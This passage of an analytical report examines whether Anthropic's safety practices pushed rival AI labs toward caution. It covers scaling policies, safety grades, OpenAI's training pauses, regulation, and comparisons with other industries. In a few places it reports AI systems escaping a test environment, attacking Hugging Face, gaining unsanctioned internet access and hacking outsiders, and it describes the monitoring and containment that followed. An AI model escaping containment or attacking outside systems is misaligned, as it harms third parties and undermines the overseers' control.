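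In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and any internal ones that add significant risk, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated but non-binding goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard works better and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund would like other companies to commit to this kind of imitation too.

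Anthropic's old commitment to pause training was never as firm as it looked. A footnote in the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, extended this to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was also indirect. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

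Many people still took Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as binding, and some had reason to. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have gotten the impression that Anthropic was irrevocably committing itself, and that the company was responsible for this impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself this way. He said they had presented the RSP as the explicit commitment he should hold the company to, rather than any vaguer promise about not advancing capabilities.

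Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, but became more positive. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. In their view, keeping the pledge and then using its escape clause would have been worse, because Anthropic would have had a motive to argue that its models added little risk. But they also think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have caused a scandal, and a report that finds the risk too high but justifies release anyway won't draw the same reaction.

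The most important change for other labs may be Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if a rival proved careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. If every lab adopted the old rule, all would start with strong safeguards and none would have a reason to drop them. If every lab adopted the new rule, all would start with weaker ones and wait for another lab to move. A lab with a clear lead could break that deadlock, which gives Anthropic another reason to want a lead.

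Anthropic has continued to revise its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and more often, with four more versions between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July and still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Whether rivals loosened their frameworks too

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

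By the summer, the other leading companies had weakened their commitments too. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had done so by making the pledge depend on competitors. METR had credited these four companies, along with Microsoft and G42, with conditions for halting both development and deployment. The institute did not grade Microsoft or G42.

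Some of this began before version 3. In April 2025, ten months earlier, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had broadened its own escape clause along similar lines six months before that. OpenAI may have come up with its clause independently, since any company that makes a burdensome promise would like a way out if its rivals don't make the same one. Or it may have copied Anthropic's, in which case the loophole spread from Anthropic in the same way as the framework did.

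### How outsiders grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used mostly public evidence available up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies completed. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators, and the final scores are averages on the US grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

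| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
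| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas. OpenAI overtook it in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers in more varied ways. Anthropic leads OpenAI overall by 0.38 points, a little more than one step on the scale. Both companies got a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

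Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both editions, Meta rose, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same. This is evidence against a strong race to the top, at least over those months, because Anthropic's example should have led the companies behind it to improve. It is not conclusive, because the experts may expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous, so a company's grade could fall even if it did as much as before. The grades also don't show how the companies behind Anthropic would have behaved without it.

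Two of the grades are relevant to breakaway labs in general, because OpenAI's founders gave safety as a reason for starting it and Elon Musk has said the same of xAI. OpenAI ranks second and xAI seventh, with no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the panel's experts share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, an advocacy group whose chief strategy officer is among Anthropic's most persistent critics. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights, even though its customers can add the safety controls they need. Four companies did not answer the survey, which may explain some of their low marks for information sharing.

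Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said more than half of them took part this time, after little or no interest at first. A company that fills in a survey cares somewhat about how it looks, but it may not change its practices. Tegmark also has an obvious stake in believing that the survey has an impact.

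A newer tracker rates AI models instead of the companies that make them. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how safely leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Much of the research on making models behave well is public, so the gap suggests that publishing a method isn't enough to get every developer to use it.

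### Amodei's list and Calvin's

The critic from Encode, Nathan Calvin, had an exchange with Amodei in October 2026 that was partly about whether Anthropic still deserves to set an example. In a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin named nine things Anthropic had done in the past year. Four concern speed: designing its own chips, signing deals for $500 billion of computing power, letting Claude lead 26 percent of its AI development tasks, and spending heavily on computing to speed up its own research.

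The other five are about conduct. Calvin criticised version 3 of the RSP and the separate compliance framework, which has no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses internally. He objected to a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law, and to a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". He also cited a letter to Congress, since partly withdrawn, that attributed incidents of Claude hacking outsiders to a misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals.

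Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer: its support for SB 53, its biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos, an essay calling for stronger AI policy, a clash with the US Department of War, support for export controls on chips, a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, unusually long safety reports, and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. He said the items about speed were ordinary business and the RSP changes gave the company flexibility it needed. He conceded that it could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better.

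The two lists can't really be weighed against each other, because most of Amodei's items show restraint or public spirit, nearly half of Calvin's show acceleration, and a company can do a great deal of both. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were expensive, but he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of which the public can't see, forced Anthropic to act as it did.

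Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a race to the top, and that argument depends on how other labs responded, not on expense. Where there is evidence, the results are mixed. Rivals used the biological safeguards against Anthropic in their sales pitches, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued to. But OpenAI has also begun giving selected partners early access to some powerful models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, may be the most influential item on the list because it binds the other large developers whatever they think of Anthropic.

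Two of Calvin's items matter more than the rest for the race to the top. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and it wrote a weaker framework for legal purposes. Both made its other promises harder to believe, however sensible its reasons were. This matters because, in the models of racing, a careful lab can slow its rivals only if they believe it will stay careful. The sacrifices on Amodei's list have the opposite effect, since rivals have more reason to believe a company that has already given something up.

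Anthropic's commercial success might also persuade other labs to adopt its safety practices. It took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Rivals can no longer argue that strict safeguards ruin a company. But customers may have chosen Claude for its abilities, in which case its success gives other labs a reason to build better models.

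### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI became noticeably more cautious in the second half of 2026, but the order of events suggests it was responding to risks from its own models rather than to Anthropic's example. If Anthropic's example was responsible, this would be the best evidence yet for the race to the top. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

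The announcement names the attack and Astra as the causes and does not mention Anthropic. That alone proves little, since few companies credit a competitor. But four days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause so long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have been copying Anthropic when it paused.

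刘 quotes sceptical online commenters who called the pause fashionable marketing, or wondered whether labs would start to cite safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has paused for safety or for one of these other reasons. But some of the new measures use a lot of computing power for a publicity exercise. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used by the models it monitors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort legitimate and told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. If he is right, the fear of losing people did influence OpenAI, and that threat is more serious when researchers have a more careful lab to join.

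Anthropic may also have had an older and less direct influence. Three months after Anthropic's RSP, OpenAI first published the framework that made Astra's abilities a reason to act. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical level, which required stronger safeguards. This threshold seems to have changed what OpenAI did, though an attack on another company's systems would probably have alarmed OpenAI without any framework. If Anthropic helped such frameworks spread, it deserves some credit for that change.

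After a further incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, longer than its previous stop. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that it was by then running frontier training with no live internet connection and could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. These measures address OpenAI's own failures so closely that another lab's example isn't needed to explain them.

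During the second pause, OpenAI also proposed changing how labs decide whether to continue training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". The idea resembles the affirmative case that Anthropic had promised in the old RSP and then turned into a recommendation, but both companies could have taken it from those older industries. If OpenAI makes the requirement binding, it will be stricter on this point than Anthropic, which is supposed to be setting the example, and Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards will be seriously tested for the first time.

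OpenAI's use of outside assessors is a more likely case of imitation. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, OpenAI let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce begin examining its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR had studied confidential evidence at Anthropic a month earlier. But OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, because it was already ahead on outside testing in the July ratings. It also had to arrange a secure site, rules for disputes and cooling-off periods for the assessors, which probably took longer than a month.

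## What mission-driven competitors did to rivals in other industries

It is hard to tell how much credit Anthropic deserves for other labs' safety practices because there is only one AI industry to study. In nursing homes, hospitals and lending to the poor, mission-driven organisations compete with profit-seeking companies in many separate local markets, so researchers can compare markets where mission-driven organisations are common with markets where they are rare.

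Most of the studies look at the local mix of owners rather than the arrival of one careful newcomer. The risks also differ, since a bad nursing home endangers only its own residents, while an unsafe AI company could endanger people who don't use its products. But the studies can still show whether careful organisations tend to improve their rivals or come to resemble them.

### Nursing homes

The most encouraging evidence for a race to the top comes from American nursing homes. In *Competitive spillovers across nonprofit and profit nursing homes*, Grabowski and Hirth (2003) asked whether for-profit homes give better care where nonprofits have a larger share of the market. *The Commercialization of Nursing Home Care*, by Mitchell, Venkatraman and colleagues, reports that the 2003 study used federal inspection data. The database covers almost every nursing home in the country and records staffing,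 residents' conditions and the deficiencies inspectors find.

A simple comparison of places could mislead, because nonprofits are more common in wealthier areas, where care might be better anyway. Grabowski and Hirth therefore used *instrumental variables*, a method that relies on a factor that affects quality only by changing the nonprofit share, and counts only the differences in share which that factor explains. They found that a larger nonprofit share improved quality at for-profit homes and in the market as a whole, though this result depends on the assumption that the factor has no other influence on quality.

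One proposed explanation is that nonprofit status acts as a signal of quality. Many nursing home residents are too frail to judge their care, and families often have to choose a home in a hurry. A nonprofit has less to gain from cutting corners, so people who can't assess quality can choose one as a precaution. For-profit homes then have to compete harder for families who can judge quality.

Nonprofit homes could also offer better care without affecting their rivals. Mitchell and colleagues found that independent nonprofits had fewer deficiencies and more staff than for-profit chains, after allowing for differences in their residents. They describe two ways such a market might develop. The nonprofits might imitate their competitors, or the market might split into segments, with nonprofits selling better care at a higher price and for-profits serving everyone else.

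More recent work favours the view that nonprofits and for-profits split the market. Cho and Zhu (2025), in *Limiting For-Profit Provision in Nursing Home Markets*, estimated a model of supply and demand for homes in California. In the model, nonprofits value each day of care they provide at about $33 beyond the profit from it, which leads them to lower their prices and quality a little to serve more people. Their quality is still higher than that of for-profits because they avoid competing with them directly by serving residents who care more about quality, many of whom pay their own bills. For-profits have lower costs and serve more of the residents who rely on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with little money.

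The division is similar in Germany, where Grant, Kesternich and Van Biesebroeck (2019), in *Entry decisions and asymmetric competition between non-profit and for-profit homes*, found that non-profit and for-profit homes compete with each other, but much less strongly than homes of the same type do.

Neither study directly contradicts Grabowski and Hirth, who measured the effect on rivals rather than the reason for the difference in quality. But if nonprofits and for-profits mostly serve different people, nonprofits put less pressure on for-profits, and any improvement they cause is probably smaller. A careful AI lab could likewise attract the cautious customers while everyone else buys from competitors, who would have no reason to change.

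### Hospitals

Among hospitals, the influence seems to run mostly from for-profits to nonprofits. In *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, Horwitz and Nichols (2007) studied which of 45 medical services American hospitals outside rural areas offered from 1988 to 2005. They compared hospitals in areas where for-profits had more than 15 percent of the market with those in areas where for-profits had less than 10 percent, adjusting for size, teaching status, local population and the number of competitors. The table gives their results for nonprofit hospitals, in percentage points.

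| Service | Profitability | Change in nonprofits' likelihood of offering it where for-profits are common |
|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery | High | +4.8 |
| MRI scans | High | +5.8 |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | Low | −5.9 |
| Psychiatric emergency care | Low | −6.0 |

Home health care and skilled nursing provide a further check, because their profitability changed during the study. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, made both quite profitable from about 1993 to 1997, before Congress cut the payments. During those years, nonprofits with many for-profit neighbours were more likely than other nonprofits to offer these services. After the cuts, they also reduced the services more sharply than other nonprofits did.

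For-profit hospitals, by contrast, offered much the same services regardless of how many nearby hospitals were nonprofit, although having nonprofit neighbours did appear to reduce their profits.

Horwitz and Nichols explain the pattern with an older theory, in which a nonprofit tries to provide as much care as it can afford. Suppose a nonprofit hospital breaks even by using income from heart surgery to pay for psychiatric emergencies. A for-profit competitor then opens nearby and attracts some of the well-insured heart patients. The nonprofit's old mix of services now loses money, so even if its managers care about psychiatric patients as much as before, it has to find more profitable work and cut some unprofitable services.

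Other motives would have produced different results. A hospital that wanted the whole community to have enough care would offer more psychiatric emergency treatment where for-profits neglected it. A nonprofit that was secretly run for profit would behave the same way everywhere. Horwitz and Nichols can't rule out a mixture, in which some nonprofits want to provide more care and others want to make money.

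The same distinction helps in judging a breakaway lab. A lab that wanted the whole industry to be safe would do more of the work its rivals neglected, even if its own position suffered, whereas one that wanted to do as much of its own work as its resources allowed would drop its most expensive precautions when competition intensified. Anthropic gave the second kind of reason when it dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that it would lose the ability to do safety research if it fell behind.

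For-profit hospitals may choose to open where profitable services are in demand, which would produce the same pattern even if they had no influence on nonprofits. Horwitz and Nichols controlled for the local population in great detail, and got similar results when they classified each market by its ownership mix at the start of the study. But they found only weak support when they compared each metropolitan area only with itself over time. Ownership changed little over the period, so that test had little variation to measure.

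Horwitz and Nichols's later study, *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011), found the same pattern among rural hospitals. Nonprofits with more for-profit competitors again offered more of the profitable services and fewer of the unprofitable ones. But rural nonprofits were still more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and they responded less to changes in a service's profitability. Competition seems to have weakened their commitment to the mission without removing it.

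A careful organisation can also lead its rivals to do less. Horwitz and Nichols cite research by Clement and colleagues, which found that for-profit hospitals provided less charity care as nonprofit hospitals provided more. An AI company could likewise rely on Anthropic's published safety research and spend less on its own. This might be efficient if the research works equally well on every company's models, but not if each model needs its own tests and safeguards.

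### Lending to the poor

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people too poor to borrow from an ordinary bank. Many began as nonprofits or relied on subsidies. In *Competition and Microfinance*, McIntosh and Wydick (2005) model what happens when such lenders face competition. In their model, a nonprofit lender wants to reach as many clients as possible, so it uses profits from its better-off borrowers to cover losses on the poorest.

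Suppose a lender earns $10 on each of 100 larger loans and loses $5 on each small one. Its profits can cover the losses on 200 small loans. If a competitor forces it to lower its interest rates so that it earns only $4 on each larger loan, it can cover only 80. Better-off borrowers gain from the lower rates, but 120 poor people lose their loans, even if every lender is as devoted to the poor as before.

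Competition also makes it harder for lenders to know how much their clients owe. The most impatient borrowers take loans from several lenders at once and become more likely to default. Lenders can't tell who these borrowers are, so they offer worse terms to everyone.

In *The Microfinance Business Model*, Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2017) examined 1,335 institutions with about 80 million borrowers in total and found that small loans to poorer clients are expensive to make. Where income doesn't cover those costs, lenders need subsidies to keep serving these clients.

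*How Rising Competition Among Microfinance Institutions Affects Incumbent Lenders* (McIntosh, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2004) followed 766 groups of borrowers at FINCA Uganda, the country's largest established microlender, between December 1998 and August 2002, as competitors entered the market. FINCA was a *village bank*, which lends without collateral to groups of twenty or more people who guarantee one another's loans. Its new competitors included other village banks, *solidarity lenders* that served groups of about five and usually asked for some collateral, and lenders to individuals, which checked their clients most thoroughly and offered the largest loans.

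Competitors tended to choose the same sorts of places, so the economists compared each group with itself before and after a competitor appeared, and removed changes that affected all groups at once. A local event that attracted lenders and also changed how people repaid could still distort the results. The table shows the average for each outcome, followed by the estimated change when a group had at least one competitor of each type. Changes in the first two rows are in percentage points, and asterisks mark statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

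| Outcome for FINCA's groups | Average | Other village bank | Solidarity lender | Individual lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who left | 5.6% | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Members with excellent repayment | 10.6% | −0.2 | −1.1* | −1.5 |
| Average loan | $135 | +$4.4 | −$3.2 | −$3.1 |
| Average savings | $53.5 | −$0.8 | −$2.3 | −$24.2* |

FINCA's clients did not leave in greater numbers when competitors arrived, but fewer had excellent repayment records. The arrival of an individual lender cut clients' average savings with FINCA by nearly half. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that many clients stayed with FINCA while also borrowing elsewhere. Lenders seem to have known informally who had defaulted, but not how much each client owed in total, so the economists recommend a credit bureau.

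The Ugandan data also covered 6,517 individual FINCA clients. When a solidarity lender arrived, clients with large businesses became much more likely to leave FINCA. In McIntosh and Wydick's model, the profits from lending to these borrowers pay for loans to the poor. But FINCA's average loan and its recruitment of new members hardly changed, so the results support the prediction about multiple loans better than the prediction that the poorest lose out.

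The type of competitor seems to have mattered as well as the number. Each additional individual lender reduced the share of excellent repayers by 2.1 points, while each additional village bank raised it by 0.7. The other measures of competition from village banks don't show this benefit, so it may not be real. If it is, a newcomer that resembles a mission-driven lender does less damage than a more commercial one, which is what the founders of a breakaway AI lab would hope.

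Bolivia fared worse when commercial lenders began to pursue microfinance clients. *Banking on competition* reports that the rate at which borrowers moved from microlenders to commercial lenders rose from 2.5 percent to more than 25 percent within a year. Debts grew, and more of the microlenders' borrowers defaulted.

A much larger study partly contradicts the idea that competition hurts the poorest borrowers. *Does competition enhance the double-bottom-line performance of microfinance institutions?* covers 1,139 lenders in 59 countries from 2005 to 2014. Competition weakened the lenders' finances and reduced the breadth of their outreach (roughly, how many people they served), but improved its depth (how poor those people were). Researchers often judge depth by average loan size, which falls when better-off borrowers leave, so a lender could appear to reach poorer people without lending any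 more to them. If the improvement is genuine, though, McIntosh and Wydick were too pessimistic in their model about how lenders respond to losing their best customers.

### What buyers can see

Good practice spread among nursing homes partly because buyers could recognise it. Since 1998 the American government had published detailed information about each home online, with little effect on which homes people chose. In December 2008 it began rating every home from one to five stars. Research cited in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* found that one-star homes then typically lost 8 percent of their market share, while five-star homes gained more than 6 percent.

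Owners with no charitable mission responded strongly to the star ratings. Nursing homes owned by private equity firms, which buy companies to increase their value, raised registered nurses' share of their staff by 1.8 percentage points more than comparable homes did. In the least concentrated markets, where families had the most choice, the difference was 3.3 points. But these homes also cut back on licensed practical nurses, whom the ratings counted as equal to cheaper assistants, so some residents may have lost care that the ratings didn't reward.

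The AI Safety Index attempts something similar for AI companies, but their customers have much less reason to act on it. A family that picks a bad home sees a relative suffer, whereas a business that buys from a reckless AI lab adds almost nothing to its own risk from a catastrophe, and everyone else shares that risk. Even a perfectly informed customer might therefore buy the more capable model. Customers are more likely to reward a lab for reliable answers or data security, because they suffer directly when these fail. Recruits may be better judges of a lab than its customers, which gives some support to Amodei's argument about attracting talent, but most recruits also gain financially if the lab grows.

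A trustworthy label can help buyers who can't see quality, as nonprofit status seems to have done in nursing homes. Nonprofits can't legally pay profits to owners, so families can infer something about a home's incentives from the label. In Hirth's theory, as Horwitz and Nichols summarise it, profit-seekers may also adopt nonprofit status, which makes the label less informative. AI founders can call their company safety-focused without accepting any such restriction, so customers learn even less from that label.

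### How large a share is enough

Hirth's theory predicts that quality differences between nonprofits and for-profits can disappear once nonprofits have a large enough share of the market. If Anthropic counts as mission-driven, AI may meet this condition more easily than the others, since Anthropic took in more money than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026.

The hospital evidence makes a large market share for mission-driven organisations less reassuring. Nearly two-thirds of American urban hospitals were nonprofit, yet nonprofits changed their services where for-profits had as little as 15 percent of the market. Even when careful organisations are the majority, they can still lose the customers whose payments fund their least profitable work. The risks from AI are also less contained than those from nursing homes. A nursing home that improves because of its neighbours helps its own residents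 even if another home stays dreadful, but one reckless AI lab could cause a catastrophe however careful the others had become.

### Whether careful firms can afford it

Mission-driven organisations can set an example only while they can afford to. Public insurance covered about four-fifths of resident days in American nursing homes at rates the government set, so careless homes could not undercut careful ones on price for most of their business. Even so, St. Ignatius, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, sold its nursing home because low Medicaid rates left it losing money. Its chief executive said in *Concerns Grow Over Quality of Care*, by KFF Health News, that the board knew of research showing worse care at for-profits and was worried about selling to one.

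AI companies compete on price and speed, and a better model can attract customers within weeks. Some safety work earns back its cost by making a product more reliable, much as open-heart surgery pays for itself at a hospital. Rivals are likely to copy that work whether or not a breakaway lab shows them how. A long delay before release is more like psychiatric emergency care, because the lab bears the cost while other people receive much of the benefit. Competition makes this second kind of safety work harder to sustain, and the founders' argument depends most on it.

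A technical lead lets a company delay in this way, as Anthropic did with Mythos, much as income from better-off borrowers lets a lender make loans to the poor. A breakaway lab that catches up with the leader therefore gives the leader less time to be careful, and a third company that catches up with both can do the same to the breakaway lab.

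## Whether a safety-focused lab makes laws and agreements easier

A lab that voluntarily delays a release can lose customers to one that doesn't. A law that delays every lab removes that disadvantage, so a breakaway lab might do the most good by helping to bring about a common rule, even if few rivals copy it willingly. When other companies call a proposed rule unworkable, a frontier lab that already follows it is evidence that they are wrong. Such a lab also employs people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and it has money to spend against the rule's opponents. But it will have to obey whatever passes, so it has a motive to ask for rules it can easily meet.

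### California's two safety bills

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have allowed the state to sue developers over poor precautions before any disaster occurred. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible after a disaster instead of enforcing precautions in advance, and it opposed creating a new state agency for frontier models.

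Legislators made many of these changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Musk, who had founded xAI by then, supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it and argued that such rules should be federal. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Three labs whose founders had all cited safety disagreed about the first serious attempt to regulate them. Anthropic's expertise clearly affected the bill's text, mostly by weakening it. That may have been worth doing if it won votes. The bill did pass the legislature, but nobody can tell whether Wiener's original version would have passed too.

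His next bill, SB 53, left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. It required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, report serious incidents to the state, and protect staff who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that the company played a key role when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger version.

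SB 53 fits the founders' hopes quite well. Several of the companies it covers had already published frameworks, so they could hardly argue that publishing one was impossible. But experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto had also recommended transparency rules, and a similar law might have passed without Anthropic. The law also copies what the leading labs already do, so it doesn't require much more of them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) conceded that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", but said they had felt like all that was possible at the time.

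Anthropic has also spent money on elections, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict state rules, had raised about $125 million by then, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's gift made the contest less one-sided, but the founders of labs that began with a promise of safety were now funding both sides. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and governors who wanted tougher rules for data centres won in several states. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's money contributed to these results.

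### The federal bill that leaked

Anthropic's work on federal law has hurt its reputation as an advocate of regulation. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft AI safety bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers point by point the company's defence, written by its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino.

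Much of the dispute was about *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Cimino said Anthropic wanted narrow preemption, and only with a very strong national standard. The draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and the common law of liability to the states. But Cimino defended common federal standards for disclosing tests and reporting incidents, the main subjects of SB 53. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't also limit regulation. Mowshowitz denied that the draft was a very strong standard, and later judged that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

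The draft would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino compared this to emergency powers over workplace hazards and said courts should guard against abuse of such a substantial power. Mowshowitz pointed out that under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

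Anthropic had some reason to fear abuse, because the government had already forced it to withdraw a model, Fable 5, in an improvised way that Mowshowitz also condemns. The same experience gives the company a selfish reason to want a high bar.

Cimino said the draft took its risk threshold from a California law, SB 53. Under that law, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic harm, yet Amodei had cited it a month earlier as a reason to slow the whole industry. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

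He also said that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas were too new to turn into law. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, because a company that circulates a bill is normally asking for what is in it. A weak draft from Anthropic may do more damage than the same draft from another company, because legislators may assume that a lab known for caution would propose strong enough rules.

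The criticism seems to have had some effect. Parekh reports that by the end of November Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. The Democrats' victory earlier that month may also have influenced him by making a stronger bill look achievable.

### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

In September Amodei began to ask for limits on the speed of AI development as well as for transparency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers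 to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators, as has OpenAI. Starting there makes sense because a lab is unlikely to slow down for long in exchange for a promise it can't check.

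Altman and Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked why the AI industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A limit on the pace of development can benefit whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

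Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, partly answers Karpf by proposing more government control. A public agency, or testers it licensed, would examine frontier models and could block their training as well as their release. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that labs use for capability research, which is close to the common rule in Gan's model. He now prefers to stop models that reach a capability threshold without matching gains in safety, because this rewards a company for making its models safer.

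Amodei listed steps that Anthropic was already taking alone. The table compares some of them with his proposed law, using Parekh's summary in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) and its sequel.

| Subject | Proposed law | What Anthropic does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new frontier model helps to build more capable ones | 60 to 90 days | 14 days |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Required | Work has begun |
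| Training | An agency can block it | Next pretraining run moved from November to January at the earliest |
| Release | An agency can block it | No general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |

Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of the dozens who had already moved. Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay and that six weeks is a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

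The delay is a real sacrifice, but its direct effect on risk is probably small. With Gan's baseline numbers, a six-week delay by one of three labs would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 74 percent if the others carried on as before. The same delay by all three would lower it to about 72 percent, and the best common rule with a delay of up to a year would lower it to 47 percent. Anthropic's steps therefore matter mainly if they help produce a rule for everyone. Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments, so rivals have less reason to count on them.

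### OpenAI's alternative

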